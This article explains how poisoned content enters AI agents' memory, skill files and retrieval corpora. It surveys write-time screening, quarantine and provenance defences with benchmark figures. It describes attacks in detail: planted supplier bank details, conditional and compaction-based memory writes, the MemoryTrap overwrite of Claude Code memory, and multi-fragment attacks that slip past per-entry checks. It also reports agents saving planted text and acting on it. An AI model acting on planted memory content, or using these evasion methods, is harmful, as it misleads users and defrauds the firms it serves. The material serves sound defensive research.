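# Write-time quarantine and provenance gating for agent memory, skill files and retrieval corpora

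## What agents store and how bad content gets in

Write-time quarantine and provenance gating are security checks on the material that AI agents keep and reuse. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calls software tools and can act on other systems, for instance by sending an email or making a payment. Quarantine means storing new content where it cannot influence the agent's answers or actions until it meets a stated condition. Provenance is the record of where content came from and what it derives from, and a provenance gate is a rule that allows or blocks uses of the content based on that record. Both checks are meant to counter poisoning, in which someone plants false or hostile content in a store to affect the agent's later behaviour. Most of the evidence on how well they work comes from 2026 preprints whose authors tested their own designs.

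### Three stores

A memory entry is text that an agent saves in one session and can retrieve in a later one, such as a user's preferred tone, the outcome of a past task or a supplier's account number. Skill files are stored in a folder that the agent loads to learn how to do a task. The folder contains an instruction file named SKILL.md and often scripts. A retrieval corpus is a collection of documents, such as a company's policies and manuals, in which a search component finds passages to supply to the model along with a question. Supplying passages this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

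The stores differ in who writes to them. People and automated crawlers usually fill a retrieval corpus, and developers, many of them strangers to the user, publish skills. Memory is harder to guard because the agent writes most of it itself, from whatever it happens to read. Memory and skill files also overlap. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's long-term memory into facts, records of past tasks, and procedures, and a procedure that an agent writes for itself is effectively a skill file. The paper rates procedures as the more damaging target because they govern what the agent does, while facts only inform its reasoning.

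### From writing to acting

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. A poisoned item causes harm in three steps, which are much the same for agent memory, skill files and retrieval corpora. Someone or something writes the item, a search or loading step brings it into the model's context (the text the model processes when it produces an answer), and the agent acts on it.

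Suppose an agent handles purchasing for a small firm. While looking into a delivery, it reads a web page that gives new bank details for one of the firm's suppliers, and it saves them in a note. Weeks later, in a fresh session, an employee asks the agent to pay that supplier's invoice. The agent finds the note in its memory and sends the money to the new account. If the page was fraudulent, the firm has paid a fraudster. The note's wording would not have revealed the fraud, because suppliers do change banks and an honest notice would read the same. Three facts outside the text could have helped: the details came from a web page of unknown ownership, nobody at the firm had confirmed them, and the agent was about to move money.

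Poisoning overlaps with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads and the model follows them as if the user had given them. David Kasabji of the IT firm Conscia explains in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) that the effect of an injection typically disappears when the conversation ends. An agent may, however, recall a planted memory weeks later in a conversation that the attacker has no part in. Dash and colleagues note that an injected instruction has to be in the context every time, whereas poisoning needs only one successful write, which an injection can cause. Lin and colleagues point out that the poisoning is over before the harmful action begins, so a detector that examines one turn at a time cannot observe both the poisoning and the harmful action.

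An agent can also save planted content without acting on it, so a low rate of harmful actions is poor evidence that its store is clean. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested agents that read a hostile document framed as an internal compliance memorandum, and they saved the planted content to memory in all 2,520 attack runs. No tested defence prevented this, because none intercepted the save command and the filters on retrieved documents did not remove the text at the settings tried. Where the agents could still recall the planted content, the results differed only in whether they then sent data out.

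### Four ways into an agent's memory

Dash and colleagues sort memory writes into four channels, by what sets off the write and what determines the stored text.

- In an explicit write, some input orders the agent to remember something, and the agent stores exactly that.
- In a write driven by the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the agent has a general policy of keeping relevant or insightful information, and the model judges incoming content against it.
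- In a compaction write, the agent summarises its history into memory because the session is ending or the context has reached its limit.
- In an experience-to-procedure write, the agent turns a task that it has just carried out into a reusable skill.

Only explicit writes copy text from their source. In the other channels, the model selects what to keep and often rephrases it, so the entry may not match any sentence the attacker wrote. The supplier note is an example of a system-prompt write. The web page contains no instruction to remember anything, but the agent saves the bank details because they look useful.

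Dash and colleagues assume an outside attacker who can only place content where the agent will come across it during ordinary work, and who cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user. They name nine weaknesses that make this access enough for an attack. Two are in the model, which receives instructions and data as one sequence of text with no structural boundary between them, and which cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts: retention policies are vague, and compaction prompts rarely ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted material. The other five are in the system design. Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the save itself, all sources share one context, and outsiders can influence when compaction happens through the length of the content they supply. New skills are not inspected either,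 and agents that refine their own skills count each run without an error as confirmation of the whole procedure, including any planted step.

To measure the consequences, the same team built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. After each task, a language model judge checked the agent's memory for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. A later session then made a related request, and the team recorded whether the response reflected the planted entry. The table gives both figures for the six classes of attack. "Followed" counts only the cases in which the write had succeeded. A strong signal means the planted text has wording or structure that a classifier could pick out, and a weak signal means it reads like legitimate content.

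| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | Signal | OpenClaw: saved / followed | HERMES: saved / followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An order to remember something | Strong | 18.25% / 44.23% | 42.67% / 86.33% |
| Conditional command insertion | An order that takes effect on a common reply from the user | Strong | 67.89% / 13.79% | 76.00% / 92.76% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | A claim repeated until a summary keeps it | Strong | 45.10% / 11.31% | 85.17% / 69.86% |
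| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false statement in the form of ordinary knowledge | Weak | 8.33% / 5.93% | 64.50% / 42.12% |
| False precedent insertion | An invented record of a past success | Weak | 31.67% / 11.72% | 73.33% / 35.45% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task that leads the agent to write a bad skill | Weak | not applicable | 58.33% / 61.67% |

The supplier's bank details are a case of policy-conformant fact injection. The study's example is a network document that presents a false login address as standard procedure. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 27% of all attempts on HERMES achieved the attacker's goal, compared with about 0.5% on OpenClaw. The same calculation changes the ranking of attacks. On OpenClaw, conditional commands got into memory nearly four times as often as explicit ones, but 9% of conditional commands and 8% of explicit ones achieved the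 attacker's goal.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap between the systems to their design. HERMES has a more permissive retention policy, compacts sooner and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw consults memory only when the agent calls a search tool. This explanation is plausible, but because the systems differ in all these respects at once, the experiment cannot separate the effect of each. The testers also ran both agents on only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. For web pages, email and Slack messages, they placed the hostile text next to the user's request and labelled it as untrusted external data. A deployed agent would fetch the page itself, perhaps with no label on it, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a purchasing agent would do on the open web.

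### Three earlier attacks and their assumptions

PoisonedRAG (2024) established the basic attack on a retrieval corpus, in which the attacker adds passages that the search returns for a chosen question and that lead the model to give the answer the attacker wanted. Practical systems split documents into chunks and use a reranker to reorder the first search results. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that many existing corpus attacks lose much of their effect after reranking, even when the first search ranked their passages high. It also presents a new attack that holds up better under chunking and reranking, so a reranker is not a dependable defence.

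AgentPoison, also from 2024, extended the idea to agents. According to Lin and colleagues, it succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the store poisoned. However, it requires an attacker who can edit the store directly, which Dash and colleagues call a strong assumption. Anyone with that access to the purchasing agent's memory could simply enter a new account number.

MINJA (2025) removed the need for access by planting records through ordinary queries to the agent. *InjecMEM* (2026), a rival attack, notes that MINJA still needs a progressive series of interactions and a set victim term to activate it. A more damaging objection is that genuine entries already in memory may weaken the attack. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested query-only injection on an agent that already held six genuine entries about the victim. With GPT-4o-mini,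 the attack succeeded in 6% of cases when the agent retrieved three memories per query and 38% when it retrieved ten; with Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded in 0% and 27%. With Llama at three memories, the injection itself worked 99% of the time, so again the agent saved false records without acting on them. The paper argues that a hospital system with millions of records would be even harder to poison, but this is an extrapolation from six entries. It would also offer little reassurance in the supplier case, where the false note may be the only entry about the supplier's bank.

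### MemoryTrap, and what has happened outside research

Cisco researchers also poisoned the memory of a widely used commercial product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in an attack they named MemoryTrap. A user asked the agent to set up an untrusted code repository and approved the installation of the packages it depended on. An installation script then overwrote the agent's memory files and global settings. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of those files into its system prompt, so it treated the planted text as a core instruction in every project, even after a reboot. When the researchers asked the altered agent where to keep an API key (a password for a software service), it recommended writing the key into the project's source code and gave no warning.

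Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. The fix gives a poisoned memory file less authority but doesn't prevent changes to the file. MemoryTrap is outside MPBench's threat model because the script altered the files directly, so a check attached to the agent's save command would never have run.

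OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, lists this kind of attack as ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The example given is an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, also from OWASP, places MemoryTrap under the same entry, but its author co-leads ASI06 and took part in the Cisco research, so the classification is not an independent endorsement of the finding.

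There is less evidence of use by real attackers. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it. The prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Every case involved a real business promoting itself, not a criminal. These were attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time. However, a fraudster could use the same method by changing only the prompt's content, for example from a slogan to an account number.

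A case with clearer criminal intent involved an instruction file, not a memory entry. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security vendor Forever Security claims to have found a planted file on a customer's machine that directed coding agents to install malware, and to have stopped it before it did meaningful damage. Attackers have also put malicious skills into public marketplaces. An expert in O'Flaherty's article says that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning but attackers do not yet use it broadly.

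### Older ideas about integrity and trust

The defences borrow from computer security of the 1970s. Kenneth Biba, working at the MITRE Corporation, proposed giving every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Under his strict rule a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it, so unreliable input can never contaminate something more reliable. An agent that has to read the open web could not work under that rule. Biba's low-water-mark variant is more practical: the program may read anything, but its own level falls to that of the lowest item it has read, and whatever it then writes gets no higher level. For a note made from several inputs,

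level(note) = min(level(input 1), level(input 2), …).

For example, a firm might give web pages level 0, employees' messages level 1 and its verified supplier records level 2. A note that the agent writes after reading an employee's question and a web page then gets level 0, however official it sounds. If the firm accepts only level 2 for changes to payment details, the note cannot redirect a payment. The variant has a well-known drawback. Levels only fall, so an agent that has read one web page writes only level-0 notes until something resets it. Raising the level of content takes a separate step by someone with the authority to do so. The rule also depends on content keeping its labels, which can be lost when an agent mixes or rewrites it. Cisco's Idan Habler calls this problem trust laundering in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*.

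Dorothy Denning generalised such schemes in 1976. In her model each item carries a label, and information may flow from one label to another only where the order of the labels permits it. Secrecy labels let information flow towards greater secrecy, while integrity labels let it flow from more trusted to less trusted, so a draft email may draw on a verified supplier record but may not update it. The order need not rank every pair of labels. For example, a firm may trust two suppliers' documents, each about that supplier's own prices, without ranking either above the other. A summary of both then takes the highest label that is no higher than either source's.

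Software attestation shows only who produced a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The producer computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and signs a statement that links the hash to the file's source or to how it was built. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a key it already trusts. For a skill file, this can establish that the folder is exactly what a named publisher released, but not that the instructions are safe, since a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious skill.

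## Screening a memory entry before it is saved

Most memory entries have no publisher to sign them, so write-time screening judges an entry by its content before the agent stores it. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) describes one such screen and tests it first on hidden instructions and then on plain false statements. The screen is part of Aegis, an open-source memory layer for agents from Karunanidhi's own company, Quantify Labs, though several of the results are unfavorable to Aegis.

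### The four stages

Each entry goes through four stages in order, and the pipeline flags it if any stage does.

1. Input validation checks the entry's structure: its length, its text encoding, and the number and nesting of its metadata fields. It ignores meaning.
2. Secret detection looks for passwords, API keys, payment card numbers and personal data. It exists to keep secrets out of long-term storage.
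3. Rule-based injection detection matches fixed patterns, such as text that tells a model to ignore its instructions, adopt another role or send data out.
4. A language model classifies the entry, but only under stated conditions.

Stage 4 runs a classifier on an entry if it came through an untrusted or unknown channel or is going into memory that several agents share, or if stage 3 flagged it but let it through. If the classifier's confidence is 0.8 or higher, the pipeline rejects the entry. If the confidence is lower but above a threshold the operator sets, the pipeline only flags the entry. In the supplier example, the note with new bank details came from a web page, so the classifier would examine it. A preference that the user typed into the agent's private memory would normally skip this stage.

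Screening in stages saves time. The first three stages run locally in tens of microseconds, compared with about 200 milliseconds for the small neural detectors in the same benchmark, while stage 4 needs a network call.

### Why recall needs a false positive rate beside it

Recall is the share of hostile items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Either is easy to perfect alone, since a detector can reach 100% recall by flagging everything or avoid all false positives by flagging nothing.

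Harmless entries usually far outnumber hostile ones, so small differences in the false positive rate matter. Suppose an agent saves 10,000 entries, of which 10 are hostile. At the rates Karunanidhi measured, ProtectAI's DeBERTa detector (66% recall, 3.9% false positive rate) would catch about 7 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 390 harmless entries. The full Aegis pipeline (83.2% recall, 0.1% false positive rate) would catch about 8 and wrongly flag about 10. Karunanidhi measured recall on hidden instructions and false positives on ordinary text.

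The benchmark's two attack sets contain 263 direct injections, which address the model openly, and 250 indirect injections, which are placed in tool output. Its harmless sets include 750 ordinary texts and 339 sentences from NotInject, a collection of harmless text that deliberately includes words detectors associate with attacks.

| Detector | Recall, direct | Recall, indirect | False positives, NotInject | False positives, ordinary text |
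|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern matching | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Aegis, stages 1–3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Aegis, all stages, GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
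| Aegis, all stages, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

At the 42.8% false positive rate measured on NotInject, an agent that helps a security team would lose about two in five harmless notes containing words common in prompt injections. The full pipeline does far better, though not quite as well as the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports 83.2% recall with a 1.5% false positive rate, but the 1.5% is for the first three stages alone.

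The results by stage are also less impressive than the totals. Before the classifier ran, the pipeline caught 155 of the 250 indirect injections. The secret detector caught all 155 because they contained strings that looked like credentials, and the injection rules caught none. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone as a judge matched or beat the full pipeline on both attack sets, with the same false positive rate on NotInject. On these figures, the pipeline's advantages over Haiku alone are speed and cost.

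### The test with 360 false statements

Karunanidhi then tested an attack that contains no instruction, using LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. The evidence for each question is somewhere within roughly 50 sessions. Aegis stored every exchange between user and assistant as a separate memory. For each question it retrieved 15 memories, and Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer from those alone or decline.

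A language model received 120 of the questions, each with its true answer. For each one, it wrote a plausible false answer and three short exchanges that presented this answer as true, reusing the question's wording so that a search would find them. One exchange gave the number of the user's Spotify playlists as 15, when the true number was 20. The model wrote the text in a single pass, without testing variants against the screen or the search. The resulting 360 entries made up 1.2% of the stored memories.

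Screening refused none of the false exchanges. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, so the memory retained 35% of its utility. A false exchange ranked first for every question, and false exchanges took up 20% of the retrieved text. That is three of 15 memories, so the search normally returned all three false exchanges.

The comparison with the detector benchmark is slightly uneven because the benchmark counts flags and the poisoning result counts refusals. A classifier score below 0.8 produces a flag without a refusal. Karunanidhi says the poison passed unflagged but counts only refusals, and does not name the classifier model used in this run. The attacker also knew the questions in advance, which is a fair assumption for a purchasing agent because anyone can guess that it will look up a supplier's account number.

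### Can the text alone give a falsehood away?

Karunanidhi argues that a better detector would not have helped, because nothing in the wording separates a false memory from a true one. A screen that checks only the text must give the same result for the same sentence every time. "You have 15 playlists" is true of one user and false of another, so a screen that rejects it for the second user also rejects it for the first. If true and false entries have the same mix of wordings, the screen rejects the same share of each. Its recall then equals its false positive rate, which is no better than chance.

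A classifier can detect some false entries because they contradict themselves or conflict with its general knowledge. Neither sign helps much with private facts, such as playlists and account numbers, which are what an agent most needs to remember. Dash and colleagues likewise found that existing defences against prompt injection give incomplete coverage of memory poisoning.

A screen can check a new entry against the true answer when the memory already holds it. In the LongMemEval test, the genuine evidence was in the store before the false entries arrived, so a comparison could have exposed the conflict between 15 playlists and 20. Karunanidhi therefore goes too far in also claiming that a screen could spot the false answer only if it already had the true one, which would make the memory unnecessary.

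However, finding a conflict doesn't show which entry is right. LongMemEval has 78 questions about knowledge updates, in which a later statement correctly replaces an earlier one. A rule that always kept the older entry would get these wrong, while always accepting the newer one would admit poisoned entries. Karunanidhi leaves the defence to retrieval and ranks memories partly by origin.

### What a check can compare an entry with

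An entry is easiest to compare with the passage the agent took it from. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) presents a check in which a language model judges several times whether the source passage supports a proposed fact. The check saves the fact only if the average support exceeds a threshold. This guards against facts that the agent invented or garbled, but it would not stop the fraudulent bank details, because they do appear on the web page.

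Comparing a new entry with existing memories provides a more independent check. MOSAIC, a memory system described in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), retrieves the stored entries most similar to the new one and uses a language model to check whether any of them contradicts it. If so, the system updates the old entry, rejects the new one or flags both for a person to review. The choice depends on which evidence is more authoritative, and if two entries give different account numbers, their wording doesn't show which to trust. A-MemGuard, as Lin and colleagues describe it, also retrieves related memories, but it compares the reasoning that each one leads to and treats disagreement as a sign of an attack.

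Timing and coverage also limit such checks. In the shared-memory server tested in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the structural contradiction detector runs only after an entry is saved, and only on properties that the server treats as single-valued. An agent could therefore read a false entry before the detector checks it. Conflicts may also be implicit. For example, a note that the user has moved to another city casts doubt on an old note about their local pharmacy, although neither mentions the other. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 conflict scenarios and found that a model may recognise that a memory is outdated and still fail to apply the newer information.

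Some memory entries can be checked against an outside record. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) addresses planted notes that claim the agent has already carried out a safety step. Its system keeps a separate log that only the agent's trusted code can write to. When the agent proposes to skip a step because its memory records the step as done, the system looks for a matching event in the log and makes the agent perform the step if there is none. In the paper's own small test, which covered three models and three tasks, including a purchase that needed the user's confirmation, no attack succeeded and the system never blocked a legitimate skip.

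The method works because the claim is about the agent's own actions, which its software can record. To check a claim about someone else, such as a supplier's bank account, the firm needs the supplier's signed contract or an employee who calls the supplier at a number already on file.

### MemPoison's consistency check

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures how well checks before saving work when they can compare a new entry with existing memories. Its benchmark has 1,227 attack cases, run on ten models including GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash. In 353 cases one record carries the whole attack, in 253 the attack is spread over several records, and in 621 a record stays inactive until a particular situation arises. The main measure is the behavioural corruption rate, the share of later responses that match what the attacker wanted.

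The write-time consistency check compares each new entry with the trusted entries already stored and calculates

risk = min(1, 0.45 × overlap + 0.35 × mismatch + 0.20 × update wording).

Overlap measures how many words the two entries share. Mismatch is 1 if they give different structured details, such as email addresses or web domains. Update wording is 1 if the new entry contains a word such as "replace" or "switch". The check takes the highest risk over all trusted entries and rejects the new entry if that risk exceeds 0.58.

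Suppose a trusted record gives a supplier's billing email and a new note says to replace it with a different address. With an overlap of 0.5, the risk is 0.225 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.775, and the check rejects the note. An honest change of address would get the same score. The false playlist count would probably pass, even though the true count is in the store. It contains no update wording, and if the check does not treat plain numbers as structured details, its risk cannot exceed 0.45.

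The table compares this check with the other defences that Gao and colleagues applied before saving an entry. Clean accuracy is measured with no attack present, and the other figures are corruption rates.

| Defence | How it judges an entry | All cases | One record | Several records | Dormant record | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
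| Consistency check | Conflict with trusted entries | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
| Language model judge | Safety and usefulness, given the source label and a summary of memory | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 93.81% |
| PromptGuard | Signs of injected instructions | 27.65% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% | 93.27% |
| Memory sanitization | Risk left after removing suspect patterns | 27.27% | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% | 92.98% |
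| EraseAndCheck | Safety after deleting suspect passages | 27.67% | 10.78% | 30.49% | 36.12% | 93.12% |
| SmoothLLM | Verdicts on slightly altered copies | 28.13% | 9.24% | 31.35% | 37.55% | 93.20% |
| Input moderation | Attempts to steer later memory | 30.82% | 14.74% | 31.63% | 39.63% | 93.60% |
| Novelty filter | Difference from trusted entries | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 94.02% |
| Perplexity filter | How improbable the text is to a language model | 58.64% | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% | 61.28% |
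| Extended perplexity filter | Improbability, drift and novelty | 30.47% | 20.72% | 28.12% | 36.97% | 93.15% |

The consistency check cuts corruption from single records by almost nine-tenths, and the language model judge cuts overall corruption by more than two-thirds. Both results look far better than 0 of 360, but the tests differ in ways that favour the defences. Many MemPoison attacks redirect the agent to an unfamiliar address or establish a new rule, and either can look suspicious. The judge also sees the source label and a summary of existing memory as well as the text. Gao and colleagues set adjustable thresholds, aiming to keep 85% of harmless entries and accepting the loss of about 15%, whereas Aegis flagged 0.1% of ordinary text.

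Clean accuracy does not measure how often the consistency check refuses honest updates. The clean runs contain only the initial background records, which bypass the check because it uses them as its reference. A separate test of RejectAll, a control that refuses every update, indicates how much over-refusal can reduce accuracy. The test withheld a necessary fact from the initial memory and then supplied it as an honest update. RejectAll blocked all the attacks, but accuracy on tasks that needed the new fact was 2.20%.

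### Entries that are plausible singly

An attack can be spread over entries that each look acceptable. For example, the purchasing agent might save three notes over several weeks: a supplier has opened a second office, that office now handles invoices, and that office uses a certain bank account. None contradicts the original account number, and each could be true. When an employee later asks the agent to pay an invoice, the search returns all three notes and the agent infers that it should use the new account. A check on the first note when it arrives can't consider the later notes because they don't exist yet.

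To test whether the combination does the harm, Gao and colleagues removed the planted fragments from the retrieved text and ran the same request again. Where the search had returned all the fragments, the corruption rate was 86.22% with them and 1.82% without them. They also compared removing one fragment with removing two, using

interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both.

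The interaction would be zero if the fragments acted independently. If the attack needed both, removing either one would have the same effect as removing both, and the interaction would equal that joint effect. The joint effect averaged 0.478 on a score of how closely the response matched the attacker's target, and the interaction averaged 0.176. Removing one fragment therefore achieves, on average, about two-thirds of what removing both does, so the fragments depend on each other heavily but not completely.

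That dependence also gives the defender more chances to stop the attack. If an attack needs three notes and a filter has an independent 30% chance of refusing each, all three get through about 34% of the time. This may be why the novelty filter, which hardly affects single-record attacks, has the lowest corruption rate in the table for attacks spread over several records. Most of the defences in the table reduce these attacks by at least 40%, so "structural blind spot", Gao and colleagues' term for them, seems strong. The term also seems strong for dormant records, since the language model judge cuts corruption from them by three-quarters. One of the paper's examples is a standing order to copy a monthly financial report to an outside address, which a careful reader could object to on the day it arrives.

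### Forcepoint's proposal to score risk

Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, from the security vendor Forcepoint, proposes adding risk points to an entry before it is saved: 30 for wording that suggests a standing order, such as "from now on", 30 for an unfamiliar contact or domain, 40 for a contradiction with stored memory, and 20 for a sensitive subject such as banking details. The source's reputation also affects the score. The proposal includes no test results. Users often say "from now on" when they state a preference, so that signal alone would flag many of the entries that memory is meant to hold.

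If the old account number were in memory, the fraudulent supplier note would score at least 60, because it contradicts that number and contains banking details. A genuine change of account would score the same. Faizan's scheme holds a contradictory entry until the user confirms it, so a genuine update would be delayed but not lost.

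## Holding new content apart until it is checked

Holding an entry, as Faizan's scheme would hold the supplier note, suits content that can't be judged true or false from its wording alone. It works only if the held content has no effect in the meantime and a person or a further check eventually determines what happens to it.

### The states of an item

Designs use different names, but most quarantine schemes can be described with five states.

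| State | What the agent can do with the item | What moves it on | The supplier note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | Nothing yet | A first check | The agent proposes to save the new bank details |
| Held | Nothing, though reviewers and checking software can read it | A check or a person's decision | The note waits while an employee telephones the supplier |
| Provisionally visible | Retrieve it for a limited time | A passed check releases it, and a failed check or a deadline removes it | The agent could find the new account number and use it |
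| Released | Use it as ordinary memory | A later alarm can revoke it | The supplier has confirmed the change |
| Rejected | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone submits it again | The supplier knows of no change |

Few items need all five. Provisional visibility is optional, and a firm would not want it for bank details. ClawHub, a skill marketplace, uses a form of holding when it blocks skills its scanners have flagged.

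*MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for agents that share memory, can also rewrite a risky item before storing it. It stores quarantined items as inactive, and a separate gate stops other agents from reusing them. Without that gate, a colleague's agent could reuse the supplier note while the purchasing agent was still waiting for a decision.

Rejected content can also leave traces in memory or influence the agent. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* requires that a rejected item leave no stored row, no entry in the search index and no new version of the memory. A comparison system that saved items first and then rolled back the bad ones failed because each item was briefly visible and the version had already advanced. The proposed design gives the agent no permission to write and sends every item through one gate. It met the storage requirement in all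 150 attack trials, but the rejected text could still reach the agent's next step of reasoning. Feeding the gate's decision back to the agent cut these leaks from 100% to 0%. These results assume accurate source labels, and the protection collapsed when an attacker forged them.

### Hiding, warning and keeping as evidence

A system that stores a doubtful item can hide it from search, return it with a warning, or keep it as evidence that a source made the claim. If the firm hides the supplier note, the agent finds only the old account number. If it adds a warning, the agent finds the new number marked "unconfirmed". If it keeps the note as evidence, the note records that a web page gave the new number, and the firm's own record of the supplier remains unchanged.

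Hiding is the most dependable of these, since a model cannot act on text it never receives. For this reason, *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) drops excluded memories from the prompt instead of annotating them. Warnings are less dependable. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) found that even when a claim was flagged as unconfirmed, the agent could still state it as fact in its answer.

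The protection also depends on hiding the right items. Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, tested quarantine by source on 11 models. Their policy excluded every record whose source was marked untrusted from retrieval. It cut the success rate of an attack delivered through tools to nearly zero, but gave little protection against MINJA, which arrives through ordinary user interactions. In one test with 500 background memories, MINJA's success rate fell only from 52% to 37%.

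Accuracy without an attack hardly changed in these tests, probably because the useful facts came from ordinary interactions that the policy did not treat as untrusted. A purchasing agent that learns delivery dates from suppliers' websites would lose more accuracy. Zang and colleagues also tried an idealised policy that kept only records consistent with verified outcomes, such as a user's explicit confirmation. It worked more consistently against both attacks, but they present it as an upper bound because it assumes such confirmation is always available and correct.

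### Bounded Provisional Visibility

Some document stores take in new material constantly, and their users want to search it immediately. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets searches return a new document before anyone has vetted it, but only for a limited time.

1. Control software runs a quick check on the document, sets a visibility budget and makes the document provisionally visible. Searches rank it alongside trusted documents.
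2. A verifier checks the source and the content. Both must pass, because an attacker may have taken over a trusted source.
3. If the document passes before the deadline, it becomes trusted. If the deadline comes first, the software hides it.
4. A hidden document that passes later becomes trusted directly, so no document has more than one provisional period.
5. If someone later finds that a trusted document is malicious, the software can revoke it.

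The rule that follows is

*E*ᵤ ≤ *T*ₚ + δ,

where *E*ᵤ is the time for which searches can return the unvetted document, *T*ₚ is the visibility budget, and δ is the delay between the deadline and the moment searches stop returning the document. In one database configuration, δ was about 0.43 seconds at the 95th percentile, so a budget of one second allowed about 1.43 seconds of exposure.

The deadline needs its own timer. If expiry waits in the same queue as verification, a backlog delays both. In a simulation with a 50-fold backlog, exposure lasted about 50 times as long as the budget with a shared queue, and about as long as the budget with a separate timer.

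Xu and colleagues tested the rule on 600 newsgroup posts with poisoned passages aimed at particular queries. The verifier was slow but always right, and the budget was one second. The table gives medians over five workloads during a heavy backlog.

| Policy | Poisoned retrievals | When a clean document first becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Show at once, never check | 49 | At once |
| Show at once, check later, no deadline | 34 | At once |
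| Show at once, check later, one-second deadline | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| Check first, then show | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |

Poisoned retrievals rose with the budget, from 1 at 0.15 seconds to 3 at 0.3 seconds and 14 at two seconds. When the verifier kept up with arrivals, the deadline did not change the count, which stayed at 3.

Clean documents became visible quickly, but under backlog all six in each workload expired before the verifier reached them. Five came back within the observation period, typically after a gap of 5.3 seconds, and one was still missing at the end. Checking documents before showing them avoided both the poison and the gaps, so a wait of about six seconds seems better for most document collections. Provisional visibility makes more sense for a source such as a live news feed. It would not help with the supplier note, because checking by telephone might take a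 day, and a one-second budget would expose the false account number without giving anyone useful early access.

Hiding documents can also cause a search to return too few results if the software filters them out after the search. In tests with 30% of documents hidden and twice as many candidates fetched as needed, 0.7% of searches returned too few results when the hidden documents were scattered at random, and 8% did when they were clustered by topic. Fetching four times as many candidates as needed eliminated the shortfall in these tests.

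The larger weakness is the verifier. Xu and colleagues replaced the perfect verifier with a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 poisoned items of the kind it was designed for but only 4 of 64 of another kind. It also refused 65 of 320 clean items. In each replay of 300 admissions, it wrongly promoted 38 poisoned items, all of which were still visible at the end. The deadline limits the exposure only of unchecked content, so it doesn't affect items the verifier has wrongly approved.

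### Evidence and belief in SAGE-Mem

*Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents SAGE-Mem, which applies the idea of evidence to agents that read both text and images. An observation can enter memory as evidence, but it becomes a belief only if it has sufficient, independent support and nothing conflicts with it. The supplier note would remain evidence because it rests on one web page and contradicts the account number on file.

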